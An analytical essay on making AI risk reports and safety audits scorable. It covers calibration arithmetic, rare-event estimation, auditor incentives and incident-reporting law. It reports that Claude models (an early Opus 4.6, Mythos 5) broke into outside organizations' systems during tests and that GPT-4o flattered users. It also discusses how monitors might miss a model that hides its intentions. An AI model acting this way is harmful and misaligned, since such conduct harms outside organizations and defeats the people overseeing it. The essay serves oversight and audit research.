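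The intelligence scale wouldn't work for the final verdict in a risk report, because its lowest band, "almost no chance", runs from 1% to 5%, which is much too wide. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. Suppose each one covers six months and gives catastrophe "almost no chance". At 1% per report, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. At 5%, it would be about 64%. Most people would find even the lower figure alarming.

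The scale also has no terms for risks below 1%. The risk could rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200, a factor of 500, without reaching the lowest band. A scale for catastrophes would need bands that each cover a factor of ten or less, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Such bands would give "very low" and "low" fixed meanings and make changes between reports easier to interpret. Nobody could score the verdicts even then, because the catastrophe would almost never happen.

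### Scoring the claims underneath

The Canadian analysts' forecasts could be scored because there were many of them, and the events they predicted often did happen. A risk report also contains many smaller claims, some of which can be shown to be false long before any catastrophe. In August, Anthropic based its argument on eight main claims, several with subclaims, each graded in words such as "unlikely" or "somewhat likely". Most are still too vague to score, but we can derive more precise predictions from them. Here are three, based on Anthropic's reports from February, April and August.

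| What Anthropic relied on | A prediction it could have logged |
|---|---|
| Classifiers guard its more capable models, and staff manually vet anyone exempt from them (February) | A tester sends a harmless request that the classifier should block through every route by which people reach these models. Every route blocks it, apart from accounts that staff have vetted |
| If earlier models had been pursuing dangerous goals, there would have been warning signs after release (April) | Over the next six months, no search finds an earlier case in which one of these models, or a version saved during training, entered an outside organization's systems without permission |
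| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from most reversible threats inside the company (August) | Outsiders stage 40 harmless sabotage attempts in Anthropic's internal systems, using ten methods that the monitoring team hasn't seen. Staff notice at least 30 within a week |

The first prediction would have failed in February, when the contractor platforms were still unfiltered. The test takes little work, and with it Anthropic would have found the gap about two months sooner. Just listing the routes might have been enough to find the gap, since Anthropic says its February report didn't consider those platforms as a source of risk.

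The second prediction would have failed in August, when Anthropic discovered the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. If the company had given its prediction a probability of 0.95, its Brier score would have been 0.9025, close to the worst possible. The break-in weakens the argument that Anthropic would have noticed warning signs, because the company overlooked this serious one for months. It doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals, especially as the model repeatedly tried to abandon the task.

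The third prediction tests Anthropic's argument that a model would probably have to try several times to do serious harm, that many of these attempts would happen where monitors are running, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then step in. If monitors catch each attempt half the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one of five attempts is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. But if the monitors are bad at detecting one method, they may never catch a model that keeps using it. That is why the outsiders in the example use ten new methods, and why Anthropic should report the result for each one as well as the total.

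The Mythos 5 incident suggests that each step in this process needs its own prediction. Anthropic's offline monitor later flagged 1% of the actions, which is still about 19 flags, and following up on just one might have been enough. The earlier problem was that Anthropic reviewed only a sample of such transcripts. Scoring only the monitor's accuracy would not have revealed this.

Smaller claims also have drawbacks. Developers may choose ones that are easy to pass, so outside reviewers should write some of them. The claims may also depend on one another. Anthropic says that if its models have stronger covert abilities than it believes, many of its other claims would fail too. Eight successes could therefore rest on one untested assumption, so they should not count as independent evidence. And a model that hides its intentions until it can do real damage might pass every such test.

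The developer also needs to state in advance what follows if a claim fails, or it can always say that its conclusion still holds. Using the earlier calculation, Anthropic could publish how sure it is of a claim, the risk if the claim is true and the risk if it is false. Others could then score its confidence in the claim, and they would know beforehand how far the overall rating should move if the claim failed. Anthropic has in effect made such an adjustment once, though it decided on it only after the claim had failed. When it learned that its filters hadn't covered the contractor platforms, it moved the February rating from "very low" to "low".

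## How much can a record of few models and rare events show?

Auditors can break a verdict such as "very low risk" into smaller predictions and score those. But a developer releases only a handful of major models a year, and the worst harms may never occur, so an auditor with a good record may have been lucky. Fairly simple arithmetic shows how much data it takes to tell skill from luck.

### What zero cases rule out

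When a developer checks n conversations and finds no case of some behavior, the true rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of finding no case is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3, so any rate above 3/n would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. This makes 3/n the "95% upper bound" on the rate.

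| Conversations with no case | Upper bound on the rate | Cases this still allows per billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

A billion queries is a realistic number, since people query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026).

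The bounds in the table assume a detector that misses nothing. If the detector catches only half of cases, ruling out a rate of one in ten million takes 60 million conversations instead of 30 million. For the roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations that OpenAI searched for new misbehavior, 3/n would be about 0.0004%. Williams and colleagues used a threshold of 0.003% instead, mainly because they did not count on their audit to notice a behavior until it had occurred ten times.

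Measuring a rare failure rate takes far more data than ruling it out. The standard error of a rate p measured from n samples is about √(p/n), so reducing the error to a tenth of p takes 100/p samples. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that this means ten million samples for a failure rate of one in 100,000.

Kim and colleagues also found that failures cluster. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and recorded when models got them wrong. On one problem, about 82% of the mistakes by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. A test set of any size would miss most of those failures if it left out that fraction. Similarly, seeing no misbehavior in a million conversations about recipes doesn't set an upper limit on how often a model would misbehave with access to a company's servers.

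### What a few quiet weeks add

In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, the reviewers were more confident in Opus 4.6 partly because the public had used it for weeks without a major incident. How much confidence this should add depends on how likely people were to discover a hidden problem in that time.

If 50 of 1,000 newly released models (5%) have a serious hidden problem, and half of these problems surface in the first weeks after release, then 25 of the 50 show no problem in that time, and neither do the 950 models without one. The chance that a model showing no problem has a hidden one is then 25/975, or 2.6%. If only one in ten of the problems surfaces, 45 of the 50 show no problem, and the chance is 45/995, or 4.5%. This is barely below the original 5%, so in that case weeks without a visible problem are almost no evidence that a model has no hidden one.

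An auditor can easily miss a problem in a released model. The model has to misbehave, somebody has to notice, they have to trace the misbehavior to the model, and the news has to reach the auditor. If each of these four steps happens 70% of the time, the auditor learns of a problem only 24% of the time, and hearing nothing lowers the probability that the model has one only from 5% to 3.8%.

The flattery in the GPT-4o update was noticed within days because millions of people could see it. The Claude break-ins were less visible. When Anthropic contacted the victims of the first three incidents in July, neither of the two organizations it could reach had detected anything. The public registry's security systems had removed Mythos 5's malicious software after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the attack only from its later review. These models were running in tests, so public use of the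 released versions could never have exposed the break-ins.

A longer record without incidents is stronger evidence that a model doesn't have a problem if each period gives the problem a new chance to appear. If the problem has a 50% chance of appearing in each period, four periods without it lower the probability that the model has it from 5% to about 0.3%. But if the model misbehaves only when it has some unusual level of access that no customer has yet given it, four periods without incidents are no more informative than one.

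### How many predictions it takes

Predictions about ordinary misbehavior can be checked much sooner than predictions about catastrophes, but it still takes many of them to tell a good auditor from a mediocre one. Suppose an auditor gives each of 20 claims a probability of 90%. We would expect 18 to come true if that figure is right, and 16 if the true figure is 80%. But an auditor whose true figure is 80% will still get 18 or more right about one time in five by luck.

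Before choosing a sample size, we have to decide how often we are willing to be wrong. A common choice is to accept a 5% chance of wrongly faulting an auditor who really is right 90% of the time, and to want an 80% chance of catching one who is right only 80% of the time. In the standard formula, these choices become the multipliers 1.645 and 0.84:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69.

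The square roots measure how much luck affects a single claim in each case, and the divisor is the gap we want to detect. The formula is approximate, and an exact calculation gives a somewhat higher number. Comparing two auditors takes more claims than checking one against a stated 90%, because luck affects both records. If the auditors answer different questions, each needs about 157 claims.

All of this assumes that the claims are independent, but claims about one model rarely are. The same grader may label all the outcomes, and one flaw in the test software can spoil many forecasts at once, as probably happened with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4.

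Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per release and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 20 claims per release and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. This raises the requirement from 69 claims to about 460, which would take roughly 24 releases, or four years at one release every two months.

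The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the number of releases needed depends heavily on it. Ten releases would be enough if the correlation were 0.1. At 0.3, reaching the same confidence would take 21 releases even with 1,000 claims about each model, because the extra claims add little information beyond the first few.

Auditors are also hard to compare when their claims nearly always come true. It takes about 790 independent claims to distinguish an auditor who is right 99% of the time from one who is right 98% of the time, because they differ only in their rare failures. Some claims may be impossible to prove wrong. METR pointed out that Anthropic never said how often, or in what way, Opus 4.6 would have to misbehave to count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a standard, almost any amount of minor misbehavior is compatible with the claim that the model has no dangerous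 goals.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

The calculations so far treat each outcome as known, although "no incident" may only mean that nobody found one.

A developer can test its search by checking whether the search finds known incidents. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found all four known break-ins. This is encouraging, but a scan that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The known cases may also be easier to find than others because the scan's designers knew what they looked like. Planting 100 invented break-ins of varied kinds would be a better test. If the scan found all of them, the 3/n rule would put its miss rate for incidents of those kinds below about 3%.

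Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the scan rejected would be much less useful for incidents this rare. Anthropic's first filter rejected about 472 million transcripts. If staff read 30,000 of them and found nothing, the upper bound would be one incident per 10,000 transcripts, which allows for about 47,000 undiscovered incidents. The real number is probably far lower, because the filter looked for web addresses and other signs of internet access, which a break-in over the internet would usually leave.

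Late discovery causes a related error. The January break-in went unnoticed until August, so a prediction that nothing of the kind had happened would have been recorded as correct if it was settled after 90 days. Auditors can settle predictions on schedule and correct the results when new evidence arrives. They should also compare models at the same age, for example by what people knew six months after each release. Otherwise a new model will seem to have fewer problems than an old one because people have had less time to find them.

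### Old results lose value

Even a long and accurate record covers models that people have stopped using and audit methods that developers have since changed. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that a dramatic change in alignment was unlikely. METR disagreed because it thought the changes in scale and training were too large for Opus 4.5's behavior to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It asked for evidence that changes of this size had made little difference before.

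One way to allow for such changes is to give older results less weight, but this limits how much a record can show. If each release counts 80% as much as the next one, even an endless record is equivalent to only (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 9 equally weighted releases, far short of the 24 in the earlier example. To reach 24, each release would have to count 92% as much as the next, which seems optimistic when developers rebuild their tests as often as they do now.

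### Getting more evidence from each release

Forecasting rates is more informative than making yes-or-no predictions because it shows how large each error is. If an auditor's forecasts typically miss by a factor of two in either direction, finding out whether they are also too low by a factor of 1.5 on average takes about 18 independent forecasts, by the same 5% and 80% standards as before. With 20 forecasts per release and a correlation of 0.3 among them, that means about six releases. OpenAI's 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 are about the right number for one release, so a few more sets like it could show whether the simulation consistently underestimates misbehavior.

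Auditors can also track milder behaviors that might precede a serious failure. If a model tries to get around a restriction in eight of every 100,000 tasks, a million tasks will contain about 80 attempts, enough to measure the rate fairly well. The same million tasks would probably contain no break-ins. METR reasoned from minor cases when it noted some low-severity misbehavior by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. It concluded that similar behaviors might remain undetected.

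This approach can fail because the link between mild and serious misbehavior can change from one model to the next. For Mythos 5, mild recklessness in tests was a poor predictor of how serious its misbehavior would get. Few models have shown both kinds of misbehavior, and only those can be used to measure how strong the link is.

Developers could collect results faster by pooling them, if they agreed on definitions, graders and time windows. Five companies with five releases a year each would pass 24 releases in about a year. The pooled record would show how well this kind of audit works in general, but not which company's auditors are best. The companies' errors would also be correlated if they all used the same auditing tool.

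An outside evaluator could instead keep a set of tests secret and run it thousands of times on every new model, so that the number of results is no longer the main limit. Large numbers of runs can reveal differences that don't show up in ordinary scores. Kim and colleagues found that among models with over 99.9% accuracy on the same kind of problem, failure rates still differed by up to a factor of 2.4. But a secret test set measures only how well auditors predict behavior in those tests, and it loses its value if developers learn its contents and train for them.

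### Estimating rare outputs

Researchers have also looked for ways to estimate very rare behavior without waiting for it to happen. Most of these methods rely on the way a language model's answers to the same question can vary. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but complied at least once with 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. Testers who sampled only one answer per request would record most of that 74% as safe.

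In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such hidden probabilities to forecast what would happen with many more questions. They estimated each question's chance of producing a particular harmful answer and found that, as they added questions, the logarithm of the highest chance roughly followed a power law. For example, if the highest chance is 10⁻⁸ among 100 questions and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 questions and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. In practice, they fitted a line to the ten riskiest questions in the test set.

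Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest chance of a harmful answer to any one of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. Their method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, while a simpler method that assumed a standard bell-shaped curve did so 72% of the time. Their method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although a model that chooses an option on a test may not act that way.

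An error of a factor of ten is large for a common behavior, but an estimate that far off is still useful when there would otherwise be none. The main limitation is that AI models wrote the questions, and the test and "deployment" questions came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users start asking different things.

Angell and colleagues use a different method, importance sampling, to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to one question. They alter the model's internal signals to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often, then sample from that version and correct for the change. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each time the answer appears, it counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a case. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, it would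 appear about 250 times. That adds up to 0.05 cases in 500 samples, which is the correct rate of one in 10,000. The answer would usually not appear at all in 500 samples from the original model.

In experiments, this method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The experiments also showed how much a single measurement can depend on a request's wording. Another model produced 25 rewordings of each request, none designed to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would comply rose from about one in a million to 19%. The 10,000 brute-force samples were far too few to confirm the lower figure, though easily enough to check the higher one. An auditor who reports a tiny rate for one wording has therefore learned little about how the model handles the topic.

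The method requires access to a model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on small models that answer a single message without extended reasoning. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) need no such access because they estimate the probability of a rare event by searching for it in stages. For example, they find the prompts that produce the most extreme tenth of responses, then search near those prompts for the most extreme tenth again. Six such steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. But an algorithm assembled the prompts from word fragments, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results don't estimate how often this happens in real use.

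Estimates this small also need a suitable score, because the log score isn't finite when the estimate is zero, and it penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) propose a family of scores that stay finite at zero and can penalize underestimates more without rewarding exaggerated estimates. In their tests on very small models, the best estimation method depended on how heavily the score penalized underestimates, so auditors would need to choose the score before they see the results.

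No published study has yet tested any of these methods against production traffic. Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested, because generating billions of queries just to check a forecast would cost too much. The developer of a popular model collects billions of queries after release, and could use them to check whether a forecast made from a few thousand conversations holds for a few billion.

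## Would keeping score improve audits or distort them?

A record long enough to separate skill from luck would take years to build, and auditors would change how they work once they knew someone was keeping score. Some of those changes would make audits more useful, but others would improve the scores while making the audits worse.

### What a public record would reward

Scoring gives auditors a reason to be specific. Nobody can score a description like "occasionally reckless", so an auditor who writes only vague descriptions ends up with no track record.

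A record would also show readers whose confidence to discount. Suppose two evaluators both say there is a 95% chance that a model will stay within its permissions, but such claims have come true 94% of the time for one evaluator and 80% for the other. A board deciding on a release should read the less reliable evaluator's 95% as about 80%. That means about a 20% chance that the model will exceed its permissions, compared with about 6% if the other evaluator had made the same claim.

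Some developers have already agreed to consider this kind of evidence by signing the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that helps general-purpose AI companies comply with the EU's AI Act. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they add a safety margin and take into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 are among the few published figures from which anyone could calculate that accuracy.

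If the log has a standing list of behaviors, it also shows which ones an audit didn't report on. In April 2025 the line for sycophancy in GPT-4o would have been blank, which is easier to notice than a missing paragraph in a long document. The line would have gone blank again after GPT-5, when OpenAI stopped including sycophancy scores in its system cards for ChatGPT models.

### How auditors could game the score

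The easiest way to get a good score is to log only claims that are very likely to hold. Comparing each entry to a baseline removes most of this advantage. Having every auditor answer the same list of questions, including some written by outsiders, also helps. But outsiders tend to ask about failures they have already heard of. Before the 2026 incidents, few people would have thought to ask whether a model would mistake the real internet for a simulation.

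Auditors may also hedge, because people remember a bold forecast that failed. An auditor who believes a behavior is 60% likely but reports the baseline of 30% adds only 0.09 to their expected Brier score, a penalty that luck can hide in a short record.

Rankings create the opposite temptation, to overstate confidence. Suppose several auditors all believe that a behavior is 60% likely, and the one with the best score wins the next contract. An auditor who honestly forecasts 60% ties with the others, but one who forecasts 100% wins outright if the behavior occurs, which they expect six times in ten. Whoever keeps the record could reduce both problems by publishing each auditor's average improvement over the baseline, with a margin of error, instead of a ranking.

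If people blame auditors for missed dangers but not for false alarms, auditors will tend to overstate risks, as Chan warned. A proper scoring rule penalizes both errors, but a slightly worse score matters little to an auditor worried about losing their license.

Developers can improve their scores by defining incidents narrowly or not looking for them. A prediction should therefore not be scored until the developer has searched an agreed number of transcripts with a method that reliably finds planted examples.

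Scoring could also make developers less open, since they publish most of these results voluntarily. OpenAI reported that its main hypothesis about deployment simulation had failed. If it had received only bad press for this, other companies would have learned not to register hypotheses. Publishing how many predictions each developer registers would give some credit for openness, but a company that registers none may still look better to a casual reader than one with visible mistakes. Only requiring developers to register predictions would fully remove that advantage.

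### What happened to financial auditors

Financial auditors have for decades issued a warning that outsiders can check. If they seriously doubt that a client can stay in business, usually over the next 12 months, they add a "going-concern" warning to their report, and researchers can later see which companies went bankrupt. Under US auditing standards, auditors are not responsible for predicting the future, and a bankruptcy without a warning does not in itself prove that the audit was poor. Investors and legislators still often treat such a bankruptcy as the auditor's mistake.

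Sundgren and Svanström (2022), in *Regulatory sanction risk and going-concern reporting practices*, matched each of 7,143 private Swedish companies that went bankrupt with a survivor whose accounts implied about the same risk. Auditors had warned about roughly 20% of the bankrupt companies and about 4.75% of the survivors. Since they were four times as likely to warn about the companies that failed, the auditors evidently knew something that the standard financial measures didn't capture.

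The study also shows that auditors caught more failures but raised more false alarms when punishment became more common. Sweden's audit regulator issued one sanction over going-concern reporting between 2004 and 2008, then 37 between 2009 and 2013. After allowing for the companies' finances and the financial crisis, Sundgren and Svanström found that warnings in the stricter period were about 8 percentage points more common among companies that failed and 1.6 points more common among survivors.

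Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how rare failure is. The researchers chose a sample in which half the companies failed. If 5% of 10,000 struggling companies failed, the same changes would add about 40 correct warnings and 154 false alarms. An AI developer might accept four needless investigations to catch one serious flaw, but would be much less willing to accept four needless cancellations.

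The sanctions may not explain all of the improvement. The warning requirement was new in 2004, and the share of failing companies that received a warning had already risen from 9.5% that year to 14.7% in 2006. But warnings also predicted bankruptcy better in the stricter period, which suggests that auditors were not just adding them indiscriminately.

In other cases, extra warnings increased false alarms without catching more failures. *There's No Place Like Home* found this among US auditors outside the four largest firms, who issued more first-time warnings if such warnings had been common in their state the year before. AI auditors might copy each other in the same way if they could see each other's forecasts, so whoever keeps the record should seal all forecasts until everyone has filed.

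There is evidence that auditors differ in skill as well as caution. *Auditor Expertise and Bank Failure* (2025), a study of 414 US banks, found that auditors with particular expertise in a state's banks missed fewer failures and gave fewer false warnings. If a record counted only missed failures, readers could not tell these auditors from ones who just warn more often.

For a well-known British record of auditors' warnings, the University of Sheffield's Audit Reform Lab examined the 250 largest listed companies that collapsed between 2010 and 2022. It found that three in four audit reports had given no warning in the year before the collapse. Scottish Financial News' *Auditors fail to sound alarm in 75% of major corporate failures* reports that one firm, EY, had warned in only 20% of its cases. Naming firms puts pressure on them to do better, but a firm could score 100% on this measure by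 warning about every client.

An auditor's score also depends on how long outcomes are tracked. Bosman estimates in *Accountability under pressure* that over 99% of going-concern warnings in the Netherlands were not followed by bankruptcy within 12 months of the date of the accounts. Over 36 months, the figure falls to 92%. Even the longer period may be unfair to auditors, because a company can be in serious trouble and survive by restructuring its debts.

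### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A going-concern warning can affect whether a company survives, since it may prompt the owners to find new money or scare off lenders. *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* found that companies with a warning went bankrupt more often than similarly distressed companies without one, and attributed the difference to the warning. The auditors may instead have seen problems that the researchers couldn't measure. Bosman considers the Dutch figures evidence against a strong self-fulfilling effect.

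An AI audit can prevent the behavior it predicts, because the developer can change the model before release. Suppose a behavior has a 40% chance of becoming common if the developer releases the model unchanged and a 5% chance if the developer applies a fix first. The developer applies the fix only if the auditor's forecast is above 20%. Any forecast above 20% then leads to the fix and a 5% chance, while any other forecast leaves the chance at 40%, so no forecast can match the actual chance.

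The Brier score no longer rewards honesty when a forecast can trigger a fix, because the usual proof assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. An auditor who writes 40% has an expected score of 0.17. Writing 21%, just enough to trigger the fix, improves the expected score to about 0.07.

Conditional predictions remove much of the problem. The auditor might predict a 40% chance of misbehavior if the model is released unchanged and a 5% chance if it is released with the fix. The reviewer then scores only the prediction whose condition was met, so the developer sees the full warning and the auditor isn't penalized if the developer acts on it.

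But a record of conditional predictions can mislead, since developers don't choose at random which warnings to act on. Suppose an auditor issues 20 warnings at 40% each, and eight of the behaviors would appear if the developer changed nothing. The developer investigates and fixes ten, including seven of the eight real problems. Only one of the ten remaining warnings comes true, so the auditor appears overconfident despite having been perfectly calibrated. An auditor could also avoid being scored on a doubtful warning by making it so alarming that the developer is sure to act.

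The EU Code already requires something like a conditional claim. Developers must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold, and update their report if one of those conditions occurs. If they also gave each condition a probability, these descriptions would form part of a prediction log.

Frozen snapshots can recover some of the outcomes that a fix hides. The developer saves the audited model with its system prompt, tools and surrounding software. After release, it replays recent conversations with both the snapshot and the released model. Suppose the auditor forecast 40 cases of a behavior per 100,000 responses, and the fixed model produces five. Production traffic alone can't show whether the warning was wrong or the fix worked. If the snapshot produces 38 cases per 100,000, the warning was right and the fix worked, but if it produces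 six, the warning was wrong and the fix did little.

Snapshots would also help with models that a company never releases. If Anthropic kept the version of Mythos 5 it rejected, it could run that version through the replayed security incident. The result would be more direct evidence about Anthropic's choice between the two versions than the follow-up experiment, which used a different copy.

A replay still has the weaknesses of any simulation. An error like OpenAI's on calculator hacking would make a correct warning look false. For mild faults, such as asking for needless confirmation, the developer could instead give the unchanged model to a small random group of users and measure the behavior directly. Developers should not use this method to test for severe faults, such as breaking into other companies' servers.

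### Who could keep the record and settle disputes?

Developers hold the transcripts, so they will have to do most of the counting. But a developer that also decides whether its own predictions came true can interpret the rules in its own favor. METR and UK AISI have the expertise to decide instead, but both depend on developers for access. They also make judgments that belong in the record, and they shouldn't decide whether their own judgments were right.

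Auditors hired by the AI companies could also have the access they need to check a developer's counts. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The agreement follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments the companies made in September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so results from different companies may not be comparable. The auditors will report to a committee of each company's board, and the public may never see what they find.

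Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor may expect a favorable report to bring more work. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into other ways to pay auditors.

They also propose several ways to check the auditors. The most ambitious is a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees auditors of US public companies. Other checks include having a separate auditor repeat an audit with the same access, measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and registering test methods in advance.

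Repeating an audit can expose careless work long before its predictions can be tested, but it can miss errors that the auditors share. If two teams had examined Mythos 5 in June and neither had included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, they could have reached the same reassuring conclusion. Scoring audits against the model's later behavior can reveal these shared errors.

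Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that would show each company's policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. Adding old predictions and their outcomes would turn it into a track record. They also want audit findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. This would keep readers from relying on outdated findings, but the tracker would need to keep expired findings and score them for the period they covered. Otherwise a developer could remove an inaccurate forecast from the record by updating the model.

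Based on these proposals, the developer could count the outcomes, its external auditor could regrade a random sample, and an oversight body could hold the log and appoint a panel to settle disputes. Brundage and colleagues recommend arbitration when companies and auditors can't resolve a disagreement, and want the audit record to include companies' objections where appropriate. In a dispute over a prediction, the panel could see the prediction's wording and the evidence but not the probability assigned to it or the forecaster's name, so that it wouldn't know whom its decision would help. Until an oversight body exists, a government institute could hold the log, as long as someone else settled the institute's own forecasts.

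### What incident-reporting rules supply

Whoever keeps the record will need data on outcomes. Governments have begun to collect some, but mainly to respond to emergencies.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Voluntary way to comply with a law | Voluntary |
| Who receives reports | State emergency office | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | A committee of the company's board |
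| Explanation of an incident | Short description | Analysis of root causes | No set format |
| Near misses | No separate category | When linked to a serious incident | No set format |
| Number of comparable tasks | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Under SB 53, developers of frontier models must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a report includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. These details aren't enough to calculate an incident rate or, in many cases, to match the incident to an audit claim.

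The law also covers only a narrow range of incidents. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Claude break-ins, so they probably wouldn't have qualified on that basis. Goodwin mentions another category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but the deception must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

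Outsiders will see little of the incident reports California collects, because the California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts them from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the state will publish anonymized, aggregated information once a year, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). That information can't show whether a prediction about a particular model was right.

Under the EU Code, developers report much more, including the model, the harm, the chain of events, and an analysis of the outputs and failed safeguards that led to the incident. They must file a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack by a model, within five days. The Mythos 5 break-in would probably qualify. These reports contain almost everything a reviewer needs to match an incident to a claim, but they go to regulators, and the Code's provisions on publication cover only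 developers' safety frameworks and summaries of their model reports.

The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers include near misses in an incident report if they form a pattern plausibly connected to the incident. A near miss can also require a developer to update its report on the model. But the Code doesn't require a regular count of near misses, which would be more useful for scoring than a count of serious incidents because near misses are more common.

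The accord mainly contributes external auditors with access, rather than data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The auditors will check whether a company's monitoring works, which would help them judge whether "no incidents" means that nothing happened or that nobody noticed.

Late discovery remains a problem under both the California law and the EU Code, because their deadlines are counted from when the developer learns of an incident. For the January break-in, the count would have started only in August.

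Incident reports would be useful for scoring if each included a few more lines giving the exact model and configuration, the number of comparable tasks, how many transcripts the developer searched and how, and any near misses of the same kind. Companies may consider the number of tasks commercially sensitive, but they could give a range, such as one million to ten million, which would still be enough to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a thousand.
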